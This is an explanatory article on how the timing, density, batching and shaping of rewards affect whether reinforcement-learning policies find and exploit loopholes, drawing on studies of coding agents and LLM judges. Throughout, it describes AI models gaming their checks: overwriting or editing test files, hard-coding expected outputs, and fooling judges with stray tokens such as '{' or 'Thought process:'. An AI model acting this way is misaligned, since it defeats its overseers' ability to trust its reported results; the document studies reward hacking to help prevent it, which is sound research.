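# How the timing and detail of reward affect the discovery of loopholes in reinforcement learning

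## What do delay, sparsity and batching of reward mean?

Reinforcement learning trains a computer system by trial and error. The system acts, a scoring rule gives the result a number called the reward, and training makes the actions that led to high rewards more likely. Researchers have used it to build programs that play Go or control robots, and developers now use it to train language models that write code. Its weak point is the scoring rule, because designers rarely manage to write down exactly what they want, and a system that keeps improving its score can end up doing something they never intended.

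The obvious way to deal with a flawed scoring rule is to fix it, but designers can also keep the rule and change how soon after an action the system receives its scores during training, how often, in how much detail and in what groupings. How training works determines whether these changes keep the system from finding the rule's flaws.

### How training changes a policy

A policy is a rule that assigns a probability to each possible action in each situation. In modern systems the policy is usually a neural network, and training adjusts its parameters, the numbers that determine those probabilities. An episode is one run through a task from start to finish. OpenAI's introductory *Part 1* gives "trajectory" and "rollout" as synonyms.

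For example, a language model acting as a coding agent receives a bug report and a copy of a software project. It works by issuing commands to open files, edit lines and run the program. Each command and its output make up one step. When the agent signals that it is finished, a grader runs the project's tests. The agent earns 0.5 points if the code compiles and 3 more if it passes every test. The test files are in the same folder as the rest of the project, and the agent can overwrite them with tests that always pass.

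A reward belongs to a single step. The return adds up the rewards from a given step to the end of the episode, usually with later rewards counting for less. Murphy (2024), in *Reinforcement Learning*, writes it as

$$G_t = \sum_{n=t}^{T-1} \gamma^{\,n-t}\, r_n$$

where $r_n$ is the reward at step $n$, the sum runs from the present step $t$ to the last step before the episode ends at $T$, and $\gamma$ (gamma) is the discount factor, a number between 0 and 1. The formula multiplies each reward by $\gamma$ once for every step that separates it from step $t$. With $\gamma = 0.99$, in Murphy's example, a reward of 1 counts as 0.86 if it takes 15 steps to reach and 0.84 if it takes 17. With $\gamma = 1$ distance makes no difference. With $\gamma = 0$ only the immediate reward counts, and the usual word for such training is myopic.

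The discount factor can determine which behaviour scores best. Suppose the coding agent needs 40 commands for an honest repair and 5 to overwrite the tests, and collects the same 3.5 points either way. At $\gamma = 1$ the two tie. At $\gamma = 0.99$ the honest repair is worth about 2.3 at the outset and the overwriting about 3.3, because overwriting the tests takes fewer commands.

Training then turns returns into changes in the policy. REINFORCE, a basic method of the "policy gradient" family, updates the parameters $\theta$ after an episode as follows:

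$$\theta \leftarrow \theta + \eta \sum_{k} \gamma^{k-1}\,\bigl(G_k - b(s_k)\bigr)\,\nabla_\theta \log \pi_\theta(a_k \mid s_k)$$

The last factor, $\nabla_\theta \log \pi_\theta(a_k \mid s_k)$, is the direction in which to move the parameters to make action $a_k$ more probable in situation $s_k$. The size of the move depends on the learning rate $\eta$ and on the bracket, which also sets its sign. In the bracket, $G_k$ is the return from that step onwards, and $b(s_k)$ is a baseline, commonly an estimate of the return the policy normally gets from that situation. GRPO, a variant for language models, uses the average score of several responses to the same prompt as its baseline. *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025) calls the difference between the return and the baseline the advantage. A positive advantage makes the action more likely next time, and a negative one makes it less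 likely.

With no discounting and a baseline of 1.0 throughout, an attempt that compiles but fails the tests scores 0.5, so its advantage is −0.5 and every command in it becomes slightly less probable. An attempt that fixes the bug scores 3.5, so its advantage is +2.5 and every command in it becomes more probable, including the pointless ones. An attempt that overwrites the tests gets the same score and advantage, because the formula doesn't account for how the tests came to pass. *Coding or Cheating?* (2026) makes the same point about software tasks in general: training reinforces behaviour that violates the intent of the reward just as it would a real solution.

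The sum runs only over commands that the agent actually issued. A command that appears in no episode gets no direct push in either direction, however well it would have scored. (Its probability can still drift, because all actions share the same parameters.)

Unlike the discount factor, the baseline does not change the goal of training, which is the behaviour with the highest expected return. The probabilities of all the actions in a situation sum to 1, so their gradients sum to zero, and a baseline that multiplies all the gradients equally cancels out on average. A better baseline makes learning faster or steadier by reducing the noise in the updates. Most of what follows depends on whether a given adjustment to the feedback changes the goal or only the speed and steadiness of learning.

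### Proxy rewards and loopholes

The coding agent's test score is a proxy reward, which is the score used in training as an imperfect substitute for what the designers want, in this case a correct repair. A loophole is a flaw in the proxy reward or the training set-up that lets unwanted behaviour score well. Here the loophole is the writable test folder, and the shortcut is to overwrite the tests. Reward hacking is behaviour that earns high proxy reward through a loophole. *MONA* (Farquhar, Varma and colleagues, 2025) adds the condition that the designer would not want the behaviour if they understood it, which excludes code that looks odd but is acceptable.

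*Defining and Characterizing Reward Hacking* (Skalse, Howe and colleagues, 2022) calls a proxy unhackable if raising the expected proxy return can never lower the expected true return. It proves that, across all policies that choose actions by probability, this holds only if one of the two reward functions is constant, meaning it gives the same reward whatever happens. An agent can learn nothing from a constant proxy, so every useful proxy for a non-trivial goal is hackable in this sense. The theorem shows that some change in policy would raise the proxy return and lower the true return, but not that training will lead to that change.

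A hackable proxy can also look sound at the start of training. *Correlated Proxies* (2024) defines a proxy as a reward that correlates with the true reward on the situations and actions that a base policy visits. If the untrained coding agent almost never changes the test files, passing the tests goes along with correct code in nearly all its attempts. The correlation can break once training makes rare attempts more common.

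This particular loophole can be closed directly. *Maco-RL* (2026), a system for training agents on mixed tasks, isolated the protected test files and restored them before scoring, so an agent's edits could not affect the result. But *The Verification Horizon* (2026) argues that such precautions are not enough on their own, because improving agents may still find shortcuts that nobody anticipated. *SimHack* (Deng, Bie and Ponomareva, 2026) argues that closing every loophole gets harder as training environments grow more complex. It is therefore useful to know what designers can do about the loopholes they have missed. From here on, the coding agent example assumes that the test folder stays writable.

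### Delay, sparsity and batching

Reward delay is the time, or the number of steps, between an action and the feedback on it. The coding agent already faces some delay, since it may overwrite the tests at its third command and receive its points after the fortieth. *A Survey of Temporal Credit Assignment in Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2023) distinguishes two reasons for a late outcome. Sometimes success depends on further actions, as when an agent must pick up a key long before it reaches the door it opens. In other cases, the later actions are irrelevant and the outcome just arrives late. Overwriting the tests mostly fits the second case, because the remaining 37 commands hardly affect the outcome unless the agent breaks something.

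Delay makes it hard to work out which action led to the reward. Many methods give more credit to recent actions, so they reinforce whatever came shortly before the reward, even when an early action caused it. REINFORCE without discounting instead gives all forty commands the same return when all the reward arrives at the end, and the effects of the irrelevant commands average out only over many episodes.

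A designer could also add delay outside the episode, for example by withholding the score until a project maintainer reviews the change a week later. If the training system stores the episode and attaches the score when it arrives, each attempt gets the same reward as before, and the learning happens later. The maintainer might notice the rewritten tests and mark the attempt down. The improvement would then come from what the maintainer knows, and the delay would matter only because it gave the maintainer time to find out.

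Reward sparsity is how rarely feedback arrives. Murphy defines a sparse reward as one that is zero for almost all situations and actions. The credit-assignment survey says the literature often confuses sparsity with delay. When reward is delayed, actions may still affect outcomes all the time, only late, whereas when it is sparse, outcomes barely vary with what the agent does, except in a few rare cases.

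People also use "sparse" for feedback that is rarely *given* and for feedback that is rarely *positive*. Suppose the grader picks one attempt in ten at random, runs the tests on it, and discards the rest. The agent learns from a tenth as many attempts, but the mix of honest and dishonest work among them is the same. Now suppose the grader tests every attempt, but the bug is so hard that an honest repair succeeds once in a thousand tries. Nearly all the feedback is negative, so what the agent learns depends heavily on what the few attempts that pass have in common. If most of them overwrote the tests, training reinforces overwriting the tests.

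The opposite of sparse is dense, and this word hides an ambiguity too. Reward can be dense in time, arriving at every step, or graded in value, with partial credit for partial success. A designer can choose either without the other:

| | All-or-nothing score | Graded score |
|---|---|---|
| Paid once, at the end | 3 points if every test passes, otherwise 0 | 3 points times the fraction of tests that pass |
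| Paid at every step | 1 point for each command that a checker accepts, otherwise 0 | 3 points times the change in that fraction since the previous command |

The 0.5 points for compiling already make the coding agent's reward slightly graded, though it all comes at the end. The checker in the bottom row might be a person, a program or a process reward model, which is a trained model that scores each step of a solution. Without discounting, the step-by-step changes in the right-hand column add up to the final fraction minus the starting one, so two attempts on the same bug differ by the same amount under either scheme in that column. Switching schemes therefore changes when the agent learns of its progress but not how complete attempts rank. The all-or-nothing checker may not preserve that ranking, because an agent could raise its total by issuing a long series of harmless, acceptable commands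 without fixing anything.

Batching means collecting many episodes of feedback before updating the policy. In its simplest form, REINFORCE updates after every episode. Language model training normally uses larger groups, and Deng and colleagues represent it as alternating between sampling a batch of attempts from the current policy and updating the policy on that batch. If the coding agent makes 10,240 attempts in total, the policy changes 160 times with batches of 64 and 10 times with batches of 1,024. If the agent overwrites the tests in the first attempt of a batch of 1,024, the remaining 1,023 attempts still come from the old policy, because the points it earned have had no effect yet. The larger batch also gives a less noisy average, but it does not change the score of any single attempt.

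### Trying a shortcut, reinforcing it, and the long-run optimum

Someone who asks whether a change to the feedback "prevents" reward hacking may be asking whether the policy ever tries the shortcut, whether training reinforces the shortcut once tried, or whether the shortcut is the best-scoring behaviour in the long run. These questions can easily have different answers.

Whether an agent tries a loophole depends on exploration. Bista (2026), in *Reinforcement Learning*, points out that an agent that always chooses the same action may never discover a better one. The same is true of better ways to cheat. Whether the coding agent discovers its loophole depends on how often the starting policy happens to write to the test folder. If it never does, the loophole can stay open throughout training without any update reinforcing its use.

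Reinforcing a behavior depends on credit assignment, which the credit-assignment survey distinguishes from exploration with a key-and-door example. Exploration has to produce the first success by chance, and only then can training identify which actions mattered and make them more frequent. If training fails to do this, the success is unlikely to recur. Designers would hope for that outcome when the success came from overwriting the tests, though it would be a failure of the method when the success came from a useful skill.

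The long-run optimum is the policy with the highest expected return under a given reward and set-up, whether or not any training run finds it. Farquhar and colleagues argue that when the reward does not fully match what designers want, the highest-return policies will tend not to do quite what the designers wanted. They expect this problem to become worse as exploration and optimisation improve, since better training gets closer to the optimum.

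For the coding agent, any combination of answers is possible. On an easy bug, where all its honest attempts already pass, the baseline rises to 3.5. Overwriting the tests then has an advantage of zero, so training does not reinforce it when the agent tries it. The reverse can happen if the grader pays an extra point for a correct explanation of the bug, which an agent that never looked for the bug cannot supply. An honest repair then scores 4.5 and is the optimum. But if the policy cannot yet repair anything, its baseline is 1.0, and training still strongly reinforces overwriting, which scores 3.5. As overwriting replaces other attempts, the policy may never discover the honest repair.

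A change to the training setup can affect one of these without affecting the others. Random spot checks and larger batches mainly affect how quickly training reinforces what the agent tries. Partial credit for an honest but incomplete repair might raise the baseline from 1.0 to 2.0, which cuts the advantage of overwriting from 2.5 to 1.5, but overwriting still earns full marks. Rewarding individual steps can change which behaviour is optimal, and so can changing the discount factor or, more generally, the optimisation horizon (how many future steps of reward count when training credits an action).

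Whether an agent cheats by the end of training also depends on how long the run lasts. Suppose overwriting would become the coding agent's main behaviour at update 200, and spot checks on one attempt in ten delay this to update 2,000. If both runs stop at update 1,000, the first agent will cheat and the second will not, although the same behaviour scores best in both.

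## How does a policy come to find a loophole?

Training reinforces a shortcut only if the policy produces it and the grader accepts it. Suppose the coding agent overwrites the tests in one attempt out of a thousand, and the grader gives full marks every time. With 256 attempts per update, the agent is rewarded for overwriting the tests about once every four updates. Suppose the agent also ends one attempt in twenty by declaring the bug fixed when it isn't. That happens about 13 times per update, but training doesn't reinforce it because the grader only runs the tests.

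The same two conditions apply when the grader is itself a language model. Developers use such judges to check answers that a simple program can't, by comparing each one with a reference solution. *One Token to Fool LLM-as-a-Judge* (Zhao, Liu and colleagues, 2025) describes a training run that collapsed because of a flaw in the judge. The policy stopped solving problems and wrote only openers such as "Solution" or "Thought process:", which the judge marked as correct. In a direct test on one set of questions, the judge accepted a bare "Thought process:" 67% of the time.

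Such a test shows what a judge will accept, but not which flaw a policy will learn to use. In *From Accuracy to Robustness*, Huang, Zeng and colleagues (2025) trained policies against a small off-the-shelf model and against a version of it that they had fine-tuned to grade more accurately, pairing each judge with a rule-based checker. Against the fine-tuned judge, the policy learned after about 450 training iterations to answer with a lone "{" or a long string of gibberish. It did not learn to do this against the original judge, even though that judge accepted symbols like "{" in 24% of tests. Huang and colleagues suspected that their policy was too weak to exploit the original judge's flaw.

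Lyu, Zhao and Qin (2026), in *Which Loopholes Get Found?*, propose a simpler account based on what they call exposure:

$$\text{exposure} = \hat{p} \times \text{FPR}$$

Here $\hat{p}$ is the shortcut's propensity, the share of the starting policy's responses that consist of the shortcut. FPR is the false-positive rate, here the share of problems on which the judge accepts the shortcut as a correct answer. Multiplying exposure by the number of responses per training step gives the expected number of rewarded shortcuts per step at the start of training.

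In one run, the first loophole the policy exploited was claiming that "advanced algorithms" had confirmed the answer. The starting policy made this claim in 2.1% of its responses, and the judge accepted it on 61% of problems. With 256 responses per step, that makes about 3.3 rewarded responses per step. The judge accepted a vague appeal to unnamed theorems more often, on 90% of problems, but the starting policy made that appeal in only 0.6% of its responses, which makes about 1.4 rewarded responses per step.

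### Testing exposure

Lyu and colleagues trained a small model, Qwen2.5-1.5B-Instruct, on maths problems with whole-number answers, using a judge's verdict as the only reward. They tracked 14 types of shortcut, including stray symbols, gibberish, phrases that introduce reasoning, and text made to look like a system message.

Without intervention, only 19 of the model's 174,760 responses used any of the 14 types of shortcut, so even a judge that accepted them all would have rewarded fewer than 0.03 per step. The researchers therefore made shortcuts more likely by fine-tuning the model before reinforcement learning on 2,000 of its own correct answers, some of which they had replaced with shortcuts. Each type made up 0.3%, 1.2% or 4.0% of the examples. They made three versions of the policy and rotated these percentages so that every type was tested at all three.

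The rotation separates the two factors, which can easily occur together in ordinary training, for example if a judge happens to give higher scores to a format the policy already tends to use. Here, the same judge scored the same shortcut at three different propensities.

There were 36 main runs. Four judges each graded all three versions of the policy on both hard and easy problems, for 24 runs. Three more judges graded the three versions on hard problems only, for another 9. The other 3 runs used a policy without planted shortcuts. The untrained model had solved each hard problem once or twice in eight tries and each easy one five to seven times. Every run lasted 300 steps of GRPO, with 32 prompts per step and 8 responses per prompt.

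Lyu and colleagues evaluated the policy every ten steps by having it answer 100 separate problems twice. They measured the share of outputs that used a given shortcut, were wrong and fooled the judge. They counted the shortcut as exploited once this share had risen by at least 5 percentage points at two evaluations in a row, and they dated the onset to the first of the two.

### Which shortcut comes first, and when

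The policy exploited a shortcut in 12 of the 36 runs. In all 12, the first shortcut it exploited was the one with the highest exposure. That shortcut had the highest false-positive rate in only 6 of those runs and the highest propensity in only 2. In 5 of them, it was highest on neither factor.

Planted shortcuts had made up about a quarter of the fine-tuning examples, which is a lot, so Lyu and colleagues did six more runs with only two types planted, at 3% to 3.8% of the examples in total. They chose each pair so that exposure predicted that one type would come first, and either propensity or the false-positive rate predicted the other. The type with the higher exposure came first in all six runs.

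Exposure beats the false-positive rate by a smaller margin when predicting whether a policy will exploit a given shortcut at all. Among the 24 runs with the first four judges, a randomly chosen exploited shortcut had a higher exposure than a randomly chosen unexploited one 97% of the time, and a higher false-positive rate 94% of the time. A designer who can test only the judge would therefore still learn a good deal about which shortcuts a policy is likely to exploit.

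The account also fits the two judges that Huang and colleagues compared. In the new runs, the fine-tuned judge accepted "{" on 63% of problems and the original on 13%. On hard problems, the policy exploited the fine-tuned judge in all three runs. It exploited the original in only one, which was also the only run where a shortcut's exposure against that judge was high enough. The fine-tuned judge was more accurate than the original on the policy's ordinary answers, so accuracy was a poor guide to which judge was safer.

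Onset came sooner when exposure was higher. The first exploits in the 12 runs roughly follow

$$t \approx \frac{281}{x^{1.03}}$$

where $t$ is the onset step and $x$ is the expected number of rewarded shortcuts per step at the start. Doubling $x$ roughly halves the wait. This is what one would expect if a shortcut has to collect a fixed number of rewards before it spreads, although the number wasn't very fixed: between 234 and 804 rewarded responses preceded onset. For the coding agent, the same rule would give roughly the tenfold delay supposed earlier for spot checks on one attempt in ten.

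The exact rule probably does not hold everywhere. Prime Intellect's *Systematic Reward Hacking and Prime Sprints* (2026) describes training a 1-billion-parameter model to write stories about an ancient forest, with a secret reward for using a particular word. The grader always rewarded the word, so exposure was how often the model used it beforehand.

| Secretly rewarded word | Stories with the word before training | Steps until half the stories had it |
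|---|---|---|
| Tuesday | 0.16% | more than 100 (48% at step 100) |
| copper | 0.31% | 45 |
| ocean | 0.47% | 44 |
| midnight | 1.56% | 18 |
| forgotten | 7.81% | 11 |

"Forgotten" started 25 times as common as "copper" but took over only about four times as fast. Each reward makes a word more common, which brings in more rewards, so its growth accelerates and a rare word needs only a few extra doublings to catch up. Prime Intellect also timed the rise to half of all stories, whereas Lyu and colleagues timed a rise of 5 points, which leaves less room for this acceleration. Prime Intellect concludes that rare shortcuts spread slowly but are still unsafe. The experiment supports this for "Tuesday", but before planting, all 14 maths shortcuts combined were about one-fifteenth as common as "Tuesday".

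### Why only hard problems led to exploitation

All 12 runs with exploitation used hard problems. On easy problems, shortcuts failed to spread even at exposures of up to 9.4 rewarded responses per step, so exposure alone doesn't determine whether a shortcut spreads. The other factor is how strongly GRPO reinforces each rewarded response.

Shao, Wang and colleagues (2024), in *DeepSeekMath*, introduced GRPO with an advantage that goes one step beyond subtracting the group's average. It also divides by the group's standard deviation, which measures how widely the rewards are spread:

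$$A_i = \frac{r_i - \text{mean}(r)}{\text{std}(r)}$$

Suppose the judge pays 1 for each response it accepts and 0 for the others, and accepts a share $q$ of a group of 8. The mean is then $q$, and an accepted response lies $1-q$ above it. The squared distances from the mean add up to $8q(1-q)$. To get the standard deviation of a sample of 8, one divides this sum by 7 and takes the square root. The advantage of an accepted response is therefore

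$$A = \frac{1-q}{\sqrt{8q(1-q)/7}} = \sqrt{\frac{7(1-q)}{8q}}$$

If the judge accepts one of eight responses, the mean reward is 0.125 and the standard deviation is about 0.354, so the accepted response has an advantage of 0.875 / 0.354, or about 2.47. If the judge accepts six of the eight, the mean is 0.75 and the standard deviation is about 0.463, so each accepted response has an advantage of only 0.25 / 0.463, or about 0.54. The same reward therefore produces an advantage more than four times as large in the first group. If the judge accepts all eight or none, every reward equals the mean and every advantage is zero, as *Gradient Starvation in Binary-Reward GRPO* (2026) points out.

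On hard problems, the three judges that were easy to fool accepted 19% to 23% of responses in the first ten steps. On easy problems they accepted 61% to 67%, mostly because the policy was getting the answers right. Lyu and colleagues calculate that an accepted shortcut on a hard problem had about 2.6 times the advantage it would have had on an easy one.

The judge also rejects shortcuts some of the time, and a rejection costs more on easy problems. In the two groups above, a rejected response has an advantage of −0.35 when one response in eight succeeds and −1.62 when six do. Averaged over acceptances and rejections, a shortcut's advantage is roughly

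$$\frac{\text{FPR} - q}{\sqrt{q(1-q)}}$$

A shortcut's average advantage is positive only if the judge accepts the shortcut more often than it accepts the policy's responses overall. With a false-positive rate of 63%, the advantage is about 1.1 on hard problems, where $q$ is 20%, and slightly negative on easy ones, where $q$ is 65%. With a rate of 90%, it is positive on both, but less than a third as large on the easy problems. When Lyu and colleagues multiplied the average advantage by propensity, the score separated exploited from unexploited shortcuts even better than exposure did, mainly because it ranked shortcuts on easy problems lower.

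Dividing by the standard deviation accounts for only part of the gap. Liu, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Understanding R1-Zero-Like Training*, recommend dropping the division because it gives extra weight to very easy and very hard questions, and Hugging Face's *TRL documentation* describes a setting that turns it off. Without the division, the advantages in the two example groups would be 0.875 and 0.25. The lone success would still have a much larger advantage because the average reward in its group is lower.

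The two sets of problems also came from partly different sources, so difficulty may not explain the whole difference in outcomes. But the gap in acceptance rates remained when Lyu and colleagues looked only at problems from one source.

### After the first exploit

Exposure describes the starting policy, so it goes out of date as soon as a shortcut spreads. In one run with two planted shortcuts, the judge accepted "{" on 69% of problems and "Thought process:" on 86%. At the start, the policy produced "{" nearly four times as often as "Thought process:", and it exploited "{" first, at step 40. By step 50 "Thought process:" was spreading too, and by step 300 it had replaced "{".

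The formula for the average advantage explains the reversal. Once most of a group consists of "{", the group's acceptance rate approaches 69%, so another "{" scores only about average. "Thought process:" scores above average and keeps becoming more common, provided the policy still produces it sometimes. In all six runs where a second shortcut spread later, it had a higher false-positive rate than the first. In another run, the shortcut with the higher rate had already vanished from the policy's outputs, and the first one was not displaced.

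Blocking the shortcut that the policy had exploited first didn't help much either. When Lyu and colleagues repeated the training in two runs with a rule that rejected it, the policy exploited a different shortcut, 10 steps later than before in one run and 20 in the other.

Moya, Thornley and Lin (2026), in *Verifier Errors in RLVR*, analyse this kind of growth mathematically, for a fixed grader that accepts every correct answer and some wrong ones. They show that wrong answers make up a growing share of the accepted ones exactly when

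$$(\bar{s}_H - \bar{s}_G)\cdot(\bar{s}_G - \bar{s}_N) + h\,\lVert \bar{s}_H - \bar{s}_G \rVert^2 > 0$$

Here $h$ is the share of accepted answers that are wrong. Each $\bar{s}$ is the direction in which the policy's parameters must move to make one kind of answer more probable: wrong but accepted ($H$), correct ($G$) or rejected ($N$). The first term is positive if learning to give correct answers instead of rejected ones also favours accepted errors over correct answers. It can also be negative, in which case it favours correct answers over accepted errors. The second term is never negative. If the directions stay the same, it grows with $h$, so a larger share of errors among accepted answers pushes the policy more strongly towards further errors.

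This analysis assumes perfectly smooth training, which slightly changes the probability of even a one-in-a-billion behaviour at every moment. Real training works from samples, so a shortcut that rare would be missing from nearly every batch, and whether the policy ever starts to learn it is largely a matter of luck.

### Where the first examples come from

None of the three control runs without planted shortcuts led to exploitation. A policy without planted shortcuts also failed to exploit the fine-tuned judge from Huang and colleagues' experiments, producing only 5 shortcuts in 76,800 responses. But in Huang and colleagues' experiment, a larger model with no planted shortcuts found the "{" shortcut after about 450 iterations. A 300-step run without exploitation is therefore weak evidence that a longer run or a larger model would also avoid exploitation.

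Shortcuts can also get into a policy by accident. In *Countdown-Code*, Khalifa, Khan and colleagues (2026) gave models an arithmetic puzzle along with the file that checks the answer, which the models could edit. Of eight models that went straight into reinforcement learning, only two learned to cheat. The researchers then fine-tuned models on solutions by OpenAI's o4-mini that had passed the check, about 1.2% of them by cheating. After this fine-tuning, two models that had not cheated before reached peak cheating rates of 80% to 90% during reinforcement learning, although Llama-3.1-8B still hardly cheated.

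Khalifa and colleagues also tested three small models, keeping the number of fine-tuning examples fixed and varying the share that contained cheating. Cheating spread later when that share was 5% than when it was 10% or 20%. The examples also influenced which shortcut a model used. A fine-tuned model rewrote the checking code, as o4-mini had sometimes done, whereas a model that discovered cheating without examples changed the puzzle's target number to one it could reach.

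A model's propensity to exploit a loophole is difficult to measure before training when it is very low. EleutherAI, a research group, tried to estimate how often a model would exploit flawed coding tests. It started the model's reasoning with text that led towards an exploit, then corrected for how unlikely the model was to write that text itself. Early in training, the estimates were about 300 to 100,000 times too low, because most exploits at that stage arose without such reasoning. At one early checkpoint, 62.5% of exploits had no words such as "cheat" or "bypass" in the reasoning. The model had been trying to solve the problem and had produced code that happened to exploit the test. Later in training, only 17% were like this. A policy can evidently find its first loophole without planning to, though the proportions may differ in reinforcement learning, since EleutherAI trained the model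 on examples of exploits instead.

Even an accurate estimate of a policy's propensity to cheat may not be enough to predict when cheating will take over. In 325 coding runs, Deng and colleagues found that cheating sometimes took longer to take over in policies that cheated more at the start. With the same starting policy, the timing changed with the learning rate and the order of the problems, and it varied between repeats of the same set-up. Cheating took over earlier when the policy gave more responses to each prompt, as expected if more responses mean more rewarded shortcuts per step.

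Exposure explains one of their results less well. When the prompt showed some of the tests, many wrong solutions passed those tests without being correct in general. Far fewer solutions hard-coded the expected outputs, but hard-coding was the behaviour that took over. Deng and colleagues built a simulator of training that also estimates how much a reward on one problem makes cheating more likely on others. A faulty algorithm for one problem is probably little use on the next, whereas hard-coding works wherever the tests are visible. The maths shortcuts couldn't show this difference, because an answer of "{" is the same for every problem.

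## When do rewards for partial progress create loopholes?

Training can reinforce an honest solution, like a shortcut, only after the coding agent produces it, and on a very hard bug the agent may never produce one. Designers therefore often add smaller rewards for things that tend to come before success, such as running the tests or getting one more of them to pass. This technique, called reward shaping, replaces the original reward $R$ with $R + F$, where $F$ is the shaping reward. It creates a loophole when an agent can collect a lot of $F$ without getting any closer to earning $R$.

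### Paying for motion

Randløv and Alstrøm (1998), in *Learning to Drive a Bicycle Using Reinforcement Learning and Shaping*, trained an agent to balance a bicycle and ride it to a goal. In their first experiments, as quoted in Klassen's (2016) lecture slides *Policy invariance under reward transformations*, they paid the agent whenever it headed for the goal and took nothing off when it turned back. The agent rode in circles with a radius of 20 to 50 metres around its starting point. Each lap earned a reward on the stretch towards the goal, with no penalty on the stretch back.

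OpenAI's *Faulty reward functions in the wild* (2016) describes a similar loop in CoastRunners, a boat-racing video game. Players are supposed to finish the race quickly, but the game gives points for hitting targets along the route and none for progress around the course. The researchers had assumed that a high score would mean a good race. Their agent found a lagoon where it could turn in a wide circle and repeatedly knock over the same three targets just as they reappeared. It caught fire, hit other boats and went the wrong way, but scored 20% more on average than human players. Google DeepMind (2020) treats the points for targets as a shaping reward that changed the optimal policy.

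More training would not have stopped either agent from circling, because circling earned more reward than finishing. But neither account compares the agent with one trained without the extra reward.

A student project from a Stanford course on reinforcement learning made that comparison on a small scale. A tiny network learned when to edit a buggy Python program, write a new test, run the tests or finish, while a fixed language model wrote the code. Episodes ended when the network chose to finish, or after 20 steps. In one version, the only reward was 1 point for finishing with the visible tests passing. In another, the students added eight small bonuses and penalties to encourage careful checking, such as 0.02 points for the first test run after an edit and 0.05 for writing a valid new test.

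The network solved about 74% of 29 held-out problems when trained with the single reward, but none in any of the five training runs with the bonuses. Four of those five runs had reached 80% to 90% on a smaller sample early in training, so the network had learned the task before it learned to keep collecting bonuses instead. By the end, it spent 31% of its steps running tests, compared with 8% to 9% without the bonuses. It chose to finish, which would have stopped the bonuses, on only 4% of steps instead of 15%.

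An earlier version of the reward gave credit for every test run after an edit. The students had already limited this credit to the first run, but that did not prevent the collapse. The reward had eight shaping components, and *Modularized Reinforcement Learning on LLMs* (2026), a survey, warns that each added component gives the policy something new to exploit.

The damage was probably smaller than a score of exactly zero suggests. The best behaviour under the bonuses would have been to collect them for 19 steps and then finish, which also earns the 1 point. The network never learned this, so the collapse was partly due to the short training run. The evaluation also seems to have used the network's most probable action at every step. A network that always gives another test run a slightly higher probability than finishing would then score zero, even if it sometimes finished during training.

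### Paying for position

Ng, Harada and Russell (1999), in *Policy invariance under reward transformations*, found a form of shaping that takes the profit out of going in circles. The designer gives every situation, or state, $s$ a number $\Phi(s)$ called its potential, which might be an estimate of how close the state is to the goal. When the agent moves from $s$ to $s'$, it receives

$$F(s, s') = \gamma\,\Phi(s') - \Phi(s)$$

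where $\gamma$ is the discount factor. Moving to a state with a higher potential normally earns a bonus, and moving back costs the agent that bonus. Adding up the discounted bonuses over an episode that passes through states $s_0, s_1, \dots, s_T$ gives

$$\sum_{t=0}^{T-1} \gamma^t\,\bigl[\gamma\,\Phi(s_{t+1}) - \Phi(s_t)\bigr] = \gamma^T\,\Phi(s_T) - \Phi(s_0)$$

Every potential between the first and the last is added once and subtracted once, so it cancels out. Without discounting, an agent that loops back to its starting state therefore gets no net reward from the potentials.

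A loop of three states shows the difference. The agent can move from A to B and from B to C. From C it can move to the goal, which gives 10 points and ends the episode, or back to A. Every move subtracts 1 point, and there is no discounting. A naive designer adds 2 points for each move towards the goal. A more careful one uses the potentials $\Phi(A) = 0$, $\Phi(B) = 2$ and $\Phi(C) = 4$, with a potential of 0 at the goal.

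| Move | Task reward | Naive bonus | Potential-based bonus |
|---|---|---|---|
| A to B | −1 | 2 | 2 − 0 = 2 |
| B to C | −1 | 2 | 4 − 2 = 2 |
| C back to A | −1 | 0 | 0 − 4 = −4 |
| C to the goal | 10 − 1 = 9 | 2 | 0 − 4 = −4 |

With the naive bonus, each lap loses 3 points and earns 4, for a net gain of 1. Going straight to the goal earns 13 points in total, but an agent with 60 moves can do 19 laps first and finish with 32. With the potential-based bonus, each lap earns nothing and lowers the total by 3. Going straight to the goal then earns 7 points, the same as without shaping.

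A lap from A still earns no net bonus when rewards are discounted. At $\gamma = 0.9$, the three bonuses become 1.8, 1.6 and −4. Discounted to the start of the lap, they are worth 1.8, 1.44 and −3.24, which add up to zero.

The bonus is taken back as the agent reaches the goal because an agent that could keep the potential of its final state would have a reason to end the episode wherever the potential is high. If the coding agent keeps 2 points for stopping with most of the tests passing, it can't collect them repeatedly by cycling through the same states, but it can stop at a program that passes only most of the tests. Klassen's slides give the formal condition that, without discounting, the potential of the final state must be zero.

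Under that condition, the shaping rewards from any state $s$ to the end of the episode add up to $-\Phi(s)$, whatever the agent does. Klassen's version of the proof arrives at the same point through the best return available after each action:

$$Q^*_{\text{shaped}}(s, a) = Q^*_{\text{original}}(s, a) - \Phi(s)$$

Here $Q^*(s, a)$ is the expected return from taking action $a$ in state $s$ and acting optimally afterwards. Shaping subtracts the same number from the value of every action available in a state, so the best action doesn't change. The identity also holds when the agent acts suboptimally afterwards, so nearly optimal policies stay nearly optimal.

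Potential-based shaping, like a baseline in REINFORCE, can speed up or steady learning without changing the goal. It has no effect in the simplest kind of GRPO, which gives each response a single total score. All the responses in a group start from the same prompt, so shaping shifts their totals by the same amount, and subtracting the group's average removes the shift. Shaping can help only if training credits individual steps.

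Ng, Harada and Russell also proved a converse. Apart from rescaling the reward, any other kind of added reward can make a worse policy optimal in some environment. It won't necessarily do so in the designer's environment, and many improvised bonuses are probably harmless.

It is less clear how much the safe form, potential-based shaping, speeds up learning. Ng, Harada and Russell report substantial reductions in learning time on small problems. *Benchmarking Potential Based Rewards* (2023) found only marginal gains in speed over ordinary shaping on a humanoid robot, although the potential-based rewards were much less sensitive to how large the designer made them. The ideal potential for each state would be the best return achievable from it, but a designer who already knew those values would have little need for training.

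### Loopholes that were already there

Under the theorem, shaping preserves the optimal policy of the original reward, even if that reward is bad. Suppose the designer gives the coding agent a potential equal to the fraction of tests that pass. The agent can raise the potential to its maximum with a single command that overwrites the tests. The resulting bonus is subtracted at the end of the episode, but the agent keeps the 3.5 points it would have had without shaping.

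*Specification Gaming and a Constrained Reinforcement Learning Mitigation in a Cleaning Gridworld* (Osei, 2026) describes a cleaning robot on a five-by-five grid that can carry dirt to a bin or hide it under a rug. The robot earns reward for every cell that looks clean to a sensor. Osei added potential-based shaping that rewarded the robot for moving towards the nearest dirt, or towards the bin when it was carrying some. After 500 episodes, the robot scored 23 on the sensor reward, compared with 24 for a hand-written cheating policy. It had hidden two patches of dirt and delivered none to the bin.

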